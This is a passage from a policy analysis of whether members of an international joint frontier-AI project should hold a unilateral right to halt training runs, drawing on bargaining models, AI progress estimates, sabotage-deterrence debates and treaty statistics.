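The example is not quite consistent in treating halt requests as independent. It gives an ordinary partner a 5% chance of asking for a halt in a given year, but raises this to 30% once a danger has appeared. If real dangers prompt several governments at once, their requests are correlated. Shared mistakes also correlate them, such as when every government relies on the same flawed safety test.

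To measure how often AI models make the same mistakes, Li and Hai had 28 language models approve or reject items in four tasks, including fact-checking and code review, and collected 174,384 votes. Among openly available models from different families, the average correlation between errors was about 0.6. They also prove that as the correlation approaches 1, every voting threshold gives the same result as asking a single member. Their results are about AI models, but governments may well use such models to evaluate a training run, and would then share some of their errors.

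If the eight ordinary partners' alarms have a correlation of 0.6, the chance of a halt is 60% under the unilateral right, 14% under the two-member rule and 7% under the three-member rule. The leading state's decisions do not change. For the cautious state, however, the two-member rule now succeeds 67% of the time instead of 94%, and the three-member rule 51% instead of 74%. Each partner is still 30% likely to agree, but when one misses the danger, the others tend to miss it too. No rule that the leading state would accept still gives the cautious state its 90%.

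Requests can also depend on one another, because a government that calls a halt may anger its partners and would rather another government did it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) presents a model in which an opponent of a proposal vetoes it only if the chance that nobody else will is greater than its loss from vetoing divided by its loss from letting the proposal pass. If it would lose 1 by vetoing and 4 by letting the proposal pass, it vetoes only when that chance is above 25%. When all the parties know each other's positions and each opponent would lose more from the proposal than from vetoing, the stable outcome (leaving aside randomised choices) is that one opponent vetoes and the rest stay silent.

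A unilateral halt right could therefore hide how many members share a concern. If the rival calls the halt, the leading state may see it as an attempt to slow its progress, even if three other governments were also worried and were glad to let the rival take the blame. Under a two-member rule, at least one of those governments would have to state its concern publicly for the halt to take effect.

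### Allies, pacts and second votes

Under the two-member rule, the rival can stall the project whenever it finds one supporter. Suppose it has an ally among the eight that asks for a halt whenever the rival does and never otherwise. The chance of a halt rises from 20% to 52%, and the leading state refuses to join. With two such allies, the rival can also stall the project under the three-member rule whenever it wants.

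| Assumption | One must ask | Two must ask | Three must ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| All partners decide independently | 67% | 20% | 3% |
| The eight ordinary partners' alarms have a correlation of 0.6 | 60% | 14% | 7% |
| The rival has one dependable ally | 65% | 52% | 15% |
| The rival has two dependable allies | 63% | 52% | 50% |

The leading state joins if the chance of a halt is 40% or less. If its rival has two allies, the leading state would need a rule that at least four members must support a halt, which lowers the chance of one to 13%. But under that rule, a cautious state's request would succeed only 45% of the time if other members each agree 30% of the time.

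A rival without dependable allies could try to recruit one with money or threats. The leading state would still accept the two-member rule as long as the rival could find a second vote in less than about 61% of the cases where it alone wanted a halt. The leading state can probably count on a rate that low if it has many close allies in the project, but probably not if several members depend on the rival for trade.

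Cautious states can form blocs too. If two of them promise always to support each other's requests, each is certain to get a halt under the two-member rule, even if every other partner agrees only 2% of the time. The chance of a halt in a given year rises only from 20% to 23%, and joining is still worth 88 to the leading state. If all eight ordinary partners paired up, the chance would be 34% and joining would be worth 83. The two-member rule would then in effect give everyone except the rival a unilateral right to halt.

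So a pact between two cautious states solves the case in which no rule suited both sides. It places little burden on the leading state because these partners rarely ask for halts. But the pact requires each government to support a halt it may think is unnecessary, and the leading state could pressure either of them to break the promise.

The rival might also offer its vote to any state that asked. Any cautious state could then be sure of a halt, and the leading state would again face a 34% chance of one. It would still join, although 34% is close to its limit of 40%.

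### How long a halt lasts

Suppose the cost of 50 represents a six-month halt and that shorter halts cost proportionately less. Under a unilateral right, the leading state can accept a cost of up to about 30, which is a halt of roughly three and a half months. A treaty that capped halts at three months would therefore make the unilateral right acceptable to it.

Graduated rules can do better. Suppose one member can stop the run for two weeks, at a loss of about 4, but a six-month halt requires two members. The expected loss is 0.20 × 50 from the long halts plus 0.47 × 4 from the short ones, or about 12, so joining is worth 88 to the leading state. The cautious state can always stop the run immediately, and then has two weeks to persuade one other government to support a longer halt. The rule would also have to limit renewals, because otherwise one member could halt the run for six months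 by calling thirteen short halts in a row.

Without a time limit, halts are much harder for the leading state to accept. The treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted would let its technical body pause a training run until it deemed the run safe. If an open-ended halt destroyed the project's whole value, the loss would be 100 instead of 50. Joining under the two-member rule would then be worth just over 80, and even a very small extra risk would keep the leading state out. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) points out that even a single global project would still have to set the conditions for starting and ending restrictions.

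The example covers one year, but building frontier AI may take several. Over three years, the chance of at least one halt is 96% under a unilateral right, 48% under the two-member rule and 9% under the three-member rule. If a halt at any point in those years reduces the leading state's payoff by 50, joining under the two-member rule is worth only 76 to that state, so it refuses. It might still sign if it could renegotiate the rule or leave after each year.

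### Who keeps working during a halt

A halt can stop every member's frontier work, as in Forethought's design, or only the leading state's. If the members kept national programmes but the leading state had moved its best people and chips into the joint project, a halt would mainly stop the leading state's work. Competitors outside the project would carry on in either case.

Suppose the leading state loses 50 from a halt, with 10 coming from the delay itself, such as idle chips and postponed benefits, and 40 from losing ground to competitors. If the halt also stops every serious competitor, the state loses only 10. Joining under a unilateral right is then worth 93, and the leading state accepts that right. The rival also has less reason to call a halt, since its own work would stop, unless it has a secret programme that the others cannot detect.

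How far a project falls behind during a halt depends on how fast AI is improving. One measure of AI progress is a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete with 50% success, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimate that the time horizon for largely software tasks doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). At that rate, a competitor that keeps working through a six-month halt would lengthen its models' time horizon by a factor of 2^1.67, or about 3.2. If its models could handle 10-hour tasks when the halt began, they could handle 32-hour tasks at the end.

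| Length of halt | Competitor's gain in time horizon |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | × 1.1 |
| Three months | × 1.8 |
| Six months | × 3.2 |
| One year | × 10 |

A leading state that is nine months ahead has a time horizon about 5.7 times its competitor's. After a six-month halt that stops only the leading state, it is three months ahead and the ratio is 1.8. If it started less than six months ahead, it ends the halt behind its competitor.

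The factor of 3.2 looks fairly robust as a description of the benchmark. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for uncertainty about how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10%. A 10% change in the doubling time in either direction would put the six-month gain between about 2.9 and 3.6. The time horizons were much less certain than the doubling time.

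The value of the gain is harder to judge. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from a time horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. A factor of 3.2 may therefore be a large advance at one stage and a small one at another.

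Progress on real work also seems to be slower than on the benchmark. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from METR's benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based estimates were 33 times OpenAI's own figure and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal time horizon also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than the benchmark trend implied. If progress on real work is slower, the leading state would lose less in a six-month halt than the factor of 3.2 suggests.

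On the other hand, AI is now speeding up AI research, so a halted project loses more ground to competitors each month than it would have before. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, discusses a METR assessment that Anthropic's capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. If the 3.6-month doubling time also halved, a competitor would gain a factor of 10 in six months. A leading state that could accept a halt right when the project began might then find it unacceptable a year or two later.

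Competitors outside the project are the hardest problem for its designers, because no voting rule inside the project can stop them. The MIRI Technical Governance Team, which has proposed an international agreement to halt the development of superintelligence, answers a similar objection about countries that stay out by arguing that a coalition controlling advanced chips, chip factories and access to cloud computing could detect and deter development elsewhere. In the example, the leading state accepts a unilateral halt right once it would lose less than about 30 from a halt. The coalition's controls would therefore have to slow competitors by about half, cutting the ground lost to them from 40 to just under 20.

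## What formal theory says about vetoes, exit and membership

Formal models reduce bargaining between states to a few players, a choice and a set of payoffs, and predict what each player would do if it acted rationally. Economists and political scientists built most of the models below to explain trade bodies, the European Union and the UN Security Council. Each model applies to a joint AI project only to the extent that its assumptions hold there.

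### Uncertainty and unequal contributions

Political scientists who study the rational design of international organisations treat the rules as deliberate choices by self-interested states. The founding states choose whom to admit, how to vote and how easily a member can suspend its obligations or leave. The theory assumes that they are risk-averse, meaning they prefer a certain outcome to a gamble worth the same on average.

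Two of its predictions conflict when founders choose a halt threshold. The less founders know about the effects of future decisions, the more each of them wants the power to block a bad one, which favours vetoes. But the largest contributors demand more control as contributions become more unequal, and the others grant it to keep them in. This is one explanation for the permanent members' vetoes in the Security Council and for weighted voting in the International Monetary Fund.

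Nobody knows exactly what a frontier AI model will do before it exists, which favours a halt right for every member. One member may also supply most of the chips, which favours control by that member alone. The theory does not show which effect is stronger, because each prediction holds everything else constant. It does predict that individual control shrinks as membership grows, so a unilateral halt right is more likely in a project of four states than in one of thirty.

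A dominant state has a reason to accept some limits on its control, but only if it needs the other members. *A Political Economy of International Organizations* (Malis, Rosendorff and Smith, 2024) models an organisation that finances projects which both help the members develop and serve the dominant state's private geopolitical interests. In the model, a successful design restrains the dominant state's influence so that the other members stay.

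### When nobody can enforce a vote

A majority vote to continue a training run achieves little if the outvoted members refuse to comply. In *Self Enforcing Voting in International Organizations*, Maggi and Morelli (2003) ask which voting rule works best when no outside authority can enforce the decision.

In the model, identical governments face a new proposal in each period. Each government receives a benefit B only if all of them take part in carrying out the proposal. Taking part costs a supporter θL, which is less than B, and an opponent θH, which is more than B. Each government knows only its own cost. The governments choose a voting rule at the start, before any of them knows which proposals it will oppose.

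If an outside authority could enforce the result, the best rule would usually be some form of majority. Without one, an outvoted government compares what it saves by refusing with the future cooperation it would lose. It complies only if

θH − B ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × U

Here U is a member's average gain per decision, and δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much governments value the next decision relative to the current one. Stable governments and frequent decisions make δ higher. If the condition fails, requiring a larger majority does not help, because an outvoted opponent avoids the same loss by defying four votes as by defying three. Only unanimity works, because under it no government has to act against its own interests.

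For example, suppose five states have B = 1, θL = 0.5 and θH = 1.7, and each is equally likely to support or oppose any proposal. The best enforceable rule is three votes out of five, which gives each member an average of about 0.06 per decision. An outvoted member saves 0.7 by refusing, so majority rule holds only if δ is at least 0.92. Otherwise the members must settle for unanimity, which is worth a quarter as much.

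Whether this result supports a unilateral halt right depends on which action needs every member's cooperation. If continuing a run needs it, unanimity lets any member stop the run. But if the leading state can continue alone, stopping is the action that needs everyone, and unanimity lets any member refuse to stop. In that case the result favours a right to block halts, which is the opposite of what a cautious state wants.

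The project's technical design may therefore matter more than the treaty. If every founder has a kill switch, as in Forethought's proposal, the project can continue only while all of them allow it. But if the leading state holds a full copy of the model's weights, stopping requires that state's agreement.

Maggi and Morelli also consider proposals that can work with only some of the members. Without enforcement, the supporters go ahead if there are enough of them. Opponents can stay out, as the United Kingdom did with the euro, but cannot stop the rest, so they have an exit right without a halt right. In this version, a member that stays out neither gains nor loses. The model therefore leaves out a cautious state's main worry, that a dangerous run would harm it even if it stayed out.

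Another extension distinguishes high-stakes from low-stakes proposals. For intermediate values of δ, the best arrangement is unanimity on high-stakes proposals and majority voting on the rest, because governments are more tempted to defy a vote when more is at stake. The European Union, for example, requires unanimity on foreign policy and on admitting new members. The result supports lowering the number of votes needed to halt a joint AI project once its models become dangerous enough, as a cautious member of a CERN for AI might request.

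These results assume that the members are equally powerful. Maggi and Morelli suspect, without proving it, that unequal power would change the best rule. A state that would do well even if the organisation collapsed has little reason to fear the end of cooperation, so it is the hardest to hold to a majority decision. The best rule may then give a veto only to such states. In a joint AI project, this would give a veto to the leading state but not to the cautious one.

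### Starting with a few members

Founders could also begin with a small group of committed states and admit others later. In a version of Maggi and Morelli's model, candidates appear at random and existing members decide whether to admit them. For middling values of δ, the organisation begins with unanimity, later switches to majority voting and never switches back. New members make the organisation more valuable, so a government that defies a vote has more to lose.

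For AI, this suggests that a handful of allies might each start with a unilateral halt right, then raise the number of states needed to halt a run as they admit more members. The leading state would at first face possible halts from only a few friendly governments, and a rival that joined later would need other members' support to stop a run.

The cautious founders might object that they would lose their halt right just as the AI systems were becoming dangerous. This conflict doesn't arise in the formal model, because identical members agree on the whole plan before they know who will oppose what. Real founders would already know which of them was likely to want a halt.

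Research on rational design also supports starting small. It predicts stricter entry conditions when members have strong incentives to cheat or cannot tell what a candidate wants. A demanding condition can reveal intentions, because a state that plans to obstruct the organisation gets less from membership and may decide the condition is not worth meeting. A joint AI project could require candidates to place their advanced chips under inspection before they receive a vote. This would discourage a state with only a weak interest in obstruction, but a determined rival might accept inspection to gain the power to stall the leader.

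### Putting a price on halts

The models so far assume that a state can use a veto without penalty. Rosendorff and Milner (2001), in *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions*, study escape clauses, which let a state temporarily suspend a commitment if it accepts a penalty. In their model, two identical countries first agree on the size of the penalty, k, and then set their trade barriers repeatedly.

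Each government faces pressure from its own industries, which changes unpredictably and which the other government cannot observe. A government keeps its commitment in any period when the gain from breaking it is smaller than k. If the gain is larger, the government uses the escape clause, pays k and returns to cooperation afterwards. But if k is above a critical level, a government under severe pressure abandons the agreement instead.

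An agreement without an escape clause survives only if both governments value the future enough to resist the strongest pressure they could ever face to break it. An escape clause can let the agreement survive even if they value the future much less, provided that the penalty for using the clause is low enough. If the penalty is too low, however, governments use the clause constantly and the agreement achieves little. Rosendorff and Milner note that governments invoked the antidumping clause, which is usually less burdensome to use than the traditional escape clause, more than two thousand times in the three decades after 1970.

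They also argue that escape clauses make agreements easier to reach. When states expect a deal to last, they bargain harder over its terms, because a bad bargain will hurt them for longer. If they can suspend an obligation later, the original terms matter less.

A halt right works somewhat like an escape clause, because it lets a member withdraw its consent temporarily without breaking the agreement. By this reasoning, a project should charge for halts, perhaps by making the halting state pay part of the cost of the idle chips. The leading state would then fear frivolous halts less and have more reason to sign.

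But a country that uses a trade escape clause protects one of its own industries, while a country that halts a training run stops everyone's work, so a penalty that covered the damage might be far more than a small state could pay. The countries in Rosendorff and Milner's model are also identical, so the same penalty deters both equally. In a joint AI project, a wealthy rival that stood to gain several months on the leader might pay willingly, while a small government with an honest but uncertain worry might not.

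A deposit would probably work better than a fee. The halting state would get the deposit back if independent experts found it had good reason for concern, and would lose it otherwise. This would make bad-faith halts more expensive than sincere ones, although the members would first have to agree on the experts.

### What a veto is worth when others have alternatives

A veto is less powerful against a state that can act without the organisation. Voeten (2001), in *Outside Options and the Logic of Security Council Action*, models bargaining between a superpower that can act outside the council, alone or with an ally, and other states that hold vetoes and have conflicting interests. Being able to act outside the council helps the superpower win agreements that the others would otherwise veto, though usually not on the terms it likes best.

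In a joint AI project, a cautious state that tried to impose an indefinite halt might therefore settle for two weeks of tests and some extra safeguards, because it knew the leading state could resume the run at home. Its halt right would still have improved the outcome. The bargain depends on every state correctly judging the leading state's alternative. Voeten finds that doubt about whether the superpower would act alone can lead to unilateral action that nobody wants. The same could happen here if the cautious state held out too long because it thought the leading state was bluffing.

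*Exit Costs, Veto Rights, and Integration* (Slapin 2007) looks at the opposite case, in which the reluctant state is the one that might leave. Two states choose a level of integration between 0 (none) and 1 (full). The reluctant state wants a little and its partner wants a lot. Each loses more the further the result is from its preferred level, and both incur a loss if the reluctant state leaves.

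Suppose the reluctant state prefers 0.2 and its partner prefers 0.8. With a veto, the reluctant state accepts anything up to 0.4, which is as far from 0.2 as no integration is. Its partner proposes exactly 0.4. Without a veto, the result is 0.8. If the states consider only the current negotiation, the outcome depends on what a departure would cost them:

| Cost of leaving to the reluctant state | Cost of its departure to the partner | Outcome |
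|---|---|---|
| Below 0.2 | Any | The reluctant state leaves even if it has a veto |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Above 0.4 | The partner grants a veto, and integration stops at 0.4 |
| 0.2 to 0.6 | Below 0.4 | The partner refuses a veto, and the reluctant state leaves |
| Above 0.6 | Any | The reluctant state accepts 0.8 without a veto |

So a reluctant state can win a veto only if it could manage outside the project and its partner needs it to stay. A cautious state that makes essential chipmaking equipment might be in that position, but one with nothing to withhold probably isn't, and the leading state can ignore its demand for a halt right.

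The partner can also offer a permanent veto in an organisation that nobody may leave, and it has a reason to do so if it expects to be the reluctant one some day. A leading state might accept a unilateral halt right for the same reason if it thought its partners could later want to press ahead with something it considered dangerous.

*Exit, Voice, and Cooperation* (Slapin 2009) illustrates its model with British policy in Europe. Harold Wilson threatened to leave the European Community in 1974 and declared that he had won significant concessions. Margaret Thatcher later threatened to block legislation instead and secured a rebate of two-thirds of Britain's budget contribution. But when France and Germany threatened to leave Britain out of the Single European Act, she accepted more majority voting. Slapin counts exclusion as a source of bargaining power alongside voice and exit. A halt right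 would give a state little bargaining power if the other members could expel it for using the right, or start a new project without it.

Vetoes also affect how members share the benefits. *Voting and vetoing* (1996) analyses committees in which only some members hold a veto, and finds that in equilibrium the others gain nothing from the committee's decisions. This result applies more to money and access to the technology than to safety. Even so, a cautious state that cared only about its share would want a halt right if other members had one. A leading state could expect such states to use the right to bargain for a larger share.

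Restarting a halted run raises a similar problem. *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2023) models negotiations in which each party can announce a minimum share below which it will reject any proposal, though the announcement may not turn out to be binding. If agreement must be unanimous, there is always an equilibrium in which the negotiators waste some of the gains. Efficient equilibria exist only if the group is small enough and announcements are likely enough to bind. If every member had to consent to a restart, each could demand payment for its consent, and disputes over payment could prolong a halt that began over safety. This is another reason to let a majority restart a halted run.

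### Exit rights as a counterweight

Founders can also balance a halt right with an exit right. The effect of an exit right depends on which state holds it and what that state fears.

*Insuring the weak* (Daßler, Heinkelmann-Wild and Huysmans) explains why weak states join organisations in which others can outvote them. Its model has a core group that controls decisions and a weak group that does not. The weak group gains θ from the organisation's initial policies, but the core can later adopt a policy from which it gains x and the weak group loses x.

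The weak group gets θ − x if it stays and 0 if it leaves, so with a free right to leave, it stays only while x is no larger than θ. The core knows this and limits what it takes, even if nobody threatens to leave. An exit clause can therefore matter even if no member ever uses it, and states that expect to lack a veto have good reason to demand an exit clause before they join.

The threat to leave works because leaving ends the harm. But a dangerous training run could harm a state whether or not that state had joined the project, as in the earlier worked example. With x as that harm, the weak group gets θ − x if it stays and −x if it leaves, so its threat to leave is not credible. An exit right may protect a cautious state from unfair charges or loss of access, but it cannot replace a halt right if the state fears a global catastrophe. Leaving could help only if it deprived the project of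 something essential.

Bowen, Broz and Schneider identify a related difficulty in an application to trade policy. International organisations that put national sovereignty first can never make governments take full account of the harm their policies do to other countries.

A leading state gets much more from an exit right, because it can resume a halted run at home. How much more depends on what it loses by leaving. In the worked example, joining under a unilateral halt right was worth only 67 to the leading state, because a halt reduced its payoff by 50. If it could leave and lose 20 instead, joining would be worth 87, and it would accept the halt right.

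The easier it is to leave, however, the less valuable the halt right is to the cautious state. Founders could try to make leaving moderately difficult by requiring a departing member to give up its partners' chips, its share of the project's money and any right to use the joint model. They could also require several months' notice, during which the halt would remain in force. But they would have to enforce these penalties against the most powerful member just when it had decided to leave.

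### Sabotage as an informal halt right

All this assumes that the leading state could go ahead alone. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that its rivals might not let it. A state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could dominate the others. If it lost control of the system, it would endanger everyone.

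Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to sabotage any rival AI project they consider too dangerous, starting with covert damage to training runs and escalating if that fails. The largest data centres are hard to protect, so a state should expect to lose its project if even one rival sees it that way. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

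If Hendrycks and colleagues are right, each capable rival already holds something like a unilateral halt right over a leading state. Joining a project with formal halt rights would replace sabotage with halts under agreed rules, so the leading state would lose less than if it were giving up real independence. Hendrycks and colleagues mention a joint off-switch as one way to make the standoff more stable. They give joint projects little attention, however, and note that an international "CERN for AI" has interested policymakers less than a national project.

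The argument works better for some members than for others. China may be able to sabotage an American project, so a formal halt right might add little to its power. The same right would give New Zealand a new power, because it probably could not sabotage the project. The leading state would therefore give up the most by granting a halt right to the states that most need one.

A formal right, such as a vote or a switch, is also much less risky to use than sabotage. Sabotage could lead to retaliation and perhaps war, so a government would attempt it only if it were very frightened. Members would probably use a formal right more often, because it carries no such risk. In Rosendorff and Milner's terms, sabotage is an escape clause with a very large penalty.

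Several critics doubt that the threat of sabotage would restrain a leading state. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to four of their papers in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. Iskander Rehman and colleagues argue that the threat may not deter a state, because it would lose about as much by stopping voluntarily as it would if an attack ended its project. The same reasoning could lead a state to reject a joint project, since sabotage might fail where a well-designed kill switch would not. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat is useful even against a determined state, because that state would have to divert money into protecting its data centres and its rivals could aim their threats at the riskiest methods.

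Hendrycks and Khoja propose that rivals intervene when AI systems begin to do AI research fully autonomously. David Abecassis objects that such systems might reach superintelligence within days or weeks, before anyone could respond. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections say this would take months to years. They add that deterrence does not need a precise threshold. The United States, for instance, has never specified exactly which cyberattack on its infrastructure would provoke a nuclear response.

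The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, later published a review of the dispute. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims and estimates how likely each is to hold if the ones before it do:

| Claim | Main objections | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone develops superintelligence | Nuclear weapons might still protect China | 70% |
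| China responds with attacks that delay US development by at least six months | China fears escalation, may expect to catch up, and has no clear point at which to act | 60% |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | The US might think China is bluffing, or move its work to protected or dispersed data centres | 60% |

Multiplying these estimates gives about a 25% chance that sabotage or the threat of it slows AI development by six months or more. The estimates are one researcher's judgements, but they illustrate how far the value of the leading state's outside option might fall. In the worked example, a 25% risk of a six-month delay would cut the value of going alone from 80 to 67.5, almost exactly the value of joining under a unilateral halt right.

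That comparison assumes that joining ends the danger of sabotage. It might if the rivals capable of sabotage were also members and could inspect the work. A project that included the US and its allies but left out China would remain a target. The leading state would face halts from its partners as well as attacks from its rival, so the threat of sabotage would give it no reason to accept a halt right.

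### Where the theories disagree

Scholars disagree most about whether a unilateral halt right takes anything away from the leading state. In Maggi and Morelli's basic model it does not, because action requires every member's participation and no member can be forced to take part. In Voeten's model the superpower can act alone, so a veto that bound it would take away that option. Hendrycks and colleagues think rivals would stop the leading state from acting alone, in which case it would lose little by accepting a veto.

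If sabotage is a credible threat, though, it also undermines the case for unanimity. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that rivals will not trust an agreement to halt unless they can detect violations and stop them by force. That force would provide some of the enforcement missing from Maggi and Morelli's model, and when agreements can be enforced, the best voting rule is usually a majority. The threat of sabotage may therefore make a unilateral halt right less necessary, even as it reduces what the leading state gives up by accepting one.

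The theories also differ over whether flexibility helps states to agree. Rosendorff and Milner expect states to sign more readily if they can suspend their commitments by accepting a penalty. Miettinen and Vanberg's results suggest that members are more likely to hold out for more when everyone has a veto. The two findings are compatible if stopping is easy but carries a heavy penalty, and restarting does not need everyone's consent.

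Daßler and colleagues treat the right to leave as a weak state's substitute for a veto, while Slapin finds that the possibility of exit can weaken a reluctant state, because its partners may be content to go on without it. Slapin's finding seems to fit a cautious state in a joint AI project better, unless that state supplies something essential.

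## What treaty statistics and laboratory experiments show

Researchers can test some of these theories against treaty statistics and laboratory experiments. Treaty statistics describe real governments, but because those governments chose their own rules, it is hard to separate a rule's effects from the reasons for choosing it. Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher sets the rule, but the people bargaining are often students dividing a small sum of money.

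### Which organisations give every member a veto

*Balancing design objectives* (Blake and Payton, 2015) covers the original voting rules of 266 intergovernmental organisations, about 80% of those founded between 1944 and 2005. For each organisation, it records the rule that the highest body uses for ordinary substantive decisions. About 45% of the organisations give members equal votes and decide by majority, 35% require unanimity and 20% give some members more votes than others, according to rounded figures in Forethought's *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026).

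Blake and Payton then estimated how an organisation's features affect its founders' choice of rule:

| Feature of the organisation | Rule it makes more likely | Increase in probability |
|---|---|---|
| Deals with international security | Unanimity | 48 percentage points |
| Economic, but not a bank, fund or commodity body | Unanimity | 36 points |
| Bank or fund | Weighted voting | 76 points |
| Regulates a single commodity | Weighted voting | 30 points |
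| Has a major power among its founders | Weighted voting | 8 points |

Unanimity is also less likely in organisations with more founders. If an organisation has none of these features, the estimated chance of unanimity is about 50% with five founders, 25% with fifteen and close to zero with more than forty. This fits rational design theory's prediction that individual control shrinks as membership grows.

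A joint AI project would probably have few founders and deal with security, and both features favour unanimity. But it would also depend on a few members for money and chips, which favours weighted voting. The data set groups all organisations with more than one main purpose into a single "multi-issue" category, so it offers no separate estimate for a project that combines security with costly investment.

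A major power makes surprisingly little difference. Without any of the features in the table, the chance of weighted voting is only about 2 to 7%, so the 8 percentage points that a major power adds still leave it unlikely. Outside banks and commodity bodies, major powers have mostly founded organisations in which they had no more votes than other members. They may have accepted this because they expected to get their way informally or because little was at stake, but neither would be safe to assume in a project that controlled frontier AI.

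Blake and Payton's "unanimity" category also makes these data less useful for studying halt rights. It would include both a rule requiring unanimity to continue a training run and a rule requiring unanimity to halt one, although the two have opposite effects.

### The selection problem

Such figures may not show which rules attract which states. Founders write the rules with particular members in mind, so a correlation between rules and membership may arise because the intended membership shaped the rules.

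One of Blake and Payton's examples is the International Bauxite Association, whose only developed founding member was Australia. Australia wanted unanimity, and the other founders agreed to secure its membership. The dataset records only that the organisation has a unanimity rule and includes Australia, so it cannot show whether Australia would have joined under majority voting.

This can hide even a very large effect. Suppose that states negotiate 100 joint projects, each with a leading state. In 60 of them, the leading state would refuse to join if the other members had a unilateral halt right, and in the other 40 it would join either way. The founders know this and grant the right only in those 40, so the leading state joins all 100 projects. Granting the right in every project would have kept the leading state out of 60 of them, but a researcher who compares the projects with and without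 the right finds that leading states join both kinds equally often, and may conclude that the right deters nobody.

Failed negotiations make the problem worse. If the founders insist on a halt right and the leading state refuses to join, the organisation may never be created, so a data set of existing organisations tends to leave out the cases in which a rule did the most damage to membership.

Statisticians can sometimes get around this by finding a factor that affects the rule but doesn't otherwise affect who joins. They can also use a single model for both the choice of rule and the decision to join. Both approaches depend on assumptions that are hard to check.

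### Does a safety valve attract members?

Kucik and Reinhardt (2008), in *Does Flexibility Promote Cooperation?*, took the second approach. They studied antidumping duties, which governments impose on imports they judge to be unfairly cheap. These duties are the main safety valve in the World Trade Organization (WTO) and its predecessor, letting a member suspend a trade concession without leaving. To use them, a member needs a domestic mechanism for investigating complaints and imposing duties.

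WTO membership might lead a state to set up such a mechanism, instead of the mechanism leading the state to join. Kucik and Reinhardt find that members are more likely to adopt one. After correcting for this, they still find that states with a mechanism were significantly more likely to join the WTO. These states also accepted tighter tariff limits and charged lower tariffs in practice.

This is the best statistical support for the claim that a right to suspend cooperation attracts members, and it agrees with Rosendorff and Milner's escape-clause model. The WTO's rules are the same for everyone, but states differ in whether they can use the safety valve, so the result does not depend on comparing treaties written for different groups of countries.

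A formal right may attract a state only if the state has the means to use it. In a joint AI project, a government with its own safety institute could judge a training run and defend a decision to halt it. A government without one would have to rely on other members' tests, so a halt right might do less to persuade it to join.

Like other trade escape clauses, an antidumping duty suspends only the commitments of the country that imposes it, while a halt right stops everyone's work. The closest equivalent in a joint AI project would be a right to withdraw one's own chips and staff for a few months. The trade result supports such a withdrawal right more strongly than a halt right. It does not show whether a leading state would stay away because others had a halt right.

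### Which treaty features attract ratifications

Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a “Depth versus Participation” dilemma in international cooperation?*, tested the common belief that demanding treaties attract fewer members. They coded the text of 211 global environmental treaties and protocols and counted how many countries had ratified each one by 2006. The totals ranged from 1 to 180. Their model controls for each treaty's subject and the number of years it had been open to ratification.

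| Treaty feature | Estimated change in ratifications | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Specific numerical obligations | −30% | −49% to −4% |
| Monitoring | +6% | −22% to +43% |
| Enforcement | +6% | −22% to +44% |
| Procedure for settling disputes | +29% | +1% to +65% |
| Assistance for all members | +79% | +21% to +165% |
| Assistance for developing countries | +648% | +362% to +1,111% |

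The intervals calculated from the study's standard errors are wide. The data are consistent with Bernauer and colleagues' conclusion that countries do not appear to avoid treaties with monitoring and enforcement, but also with a loss of about a fifth of ratifications. Bernauer and colleagues acknowledge that the provisions may also have been too weak to worry anyone. A kill switch in a data centre would be much stronger enforcement than most environmental treaties contain.

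In a further check, they added a variable for whether a treaty's highest body decides by unanimity. They expected unanimity to attract countries because it protects them from being outvoted. The estimated effect was slightly in the opposite direction and not statistically significant.

This is the most direct test of whether a veto changes the number of members, and it finds no effect. But it is weak evidence that a halt right would make no difference. If founders offer a veto only where it is harmless, as in the example of 100 projects, the test would give the same result. Environmental treaty bodies also rarely make decisions that put a country's most valuable technology at risk, so their members may not care much about the voting rule.

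The study gives every country equal weight. For example, it lists the Kyoto Protocol with 109 ratifications, a count that does not reflect the withdrawal of the United States. A joint AI project that recruited a hundred cautious states but lost the leading one would look like a success by this measure. Bernauer and colleagues repeated the analysis for groups of countries with different incomes, populations and types of government, and their main findings held, but none of these groups isolates the state with the best alternative to joining.

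Assistance has by far the largest effect, especially on the poorest countries. Treaties that offer it to developing countries attract more than seven times as many ratifications as similar treaties that offer none. Selection probably inflates this estimate, because negotiators offer assistance when they need many developing countries to join. Even so, the result suggests that for many weaker states, access to computing and a share of the benefits might matter more than a halt right.

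Spilker and Koubi, two members of the same research team, followed the decisions of 162 countries on 220 environmental agreements from 1950 to 2000 and found instead that "hard" treaties deter ratification. Their method uses more information than counting ratifications at the end because it follows each country over time. The disagreement is a good reason not to rely heavily on the finding that enforcement is harmless.

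Spilker and Koubi also found that countries are less likely to ratify a treaty if their law requires a legislative supermajority to approve it. In the United States, a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting, so a president willing to let other governments halt American AI training might still fail to persuade enough senators. An executive agreement would avoid the Senate, but a later president could abandon it more easily, and cautious states would know this.

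### Vetoes in the laboratory

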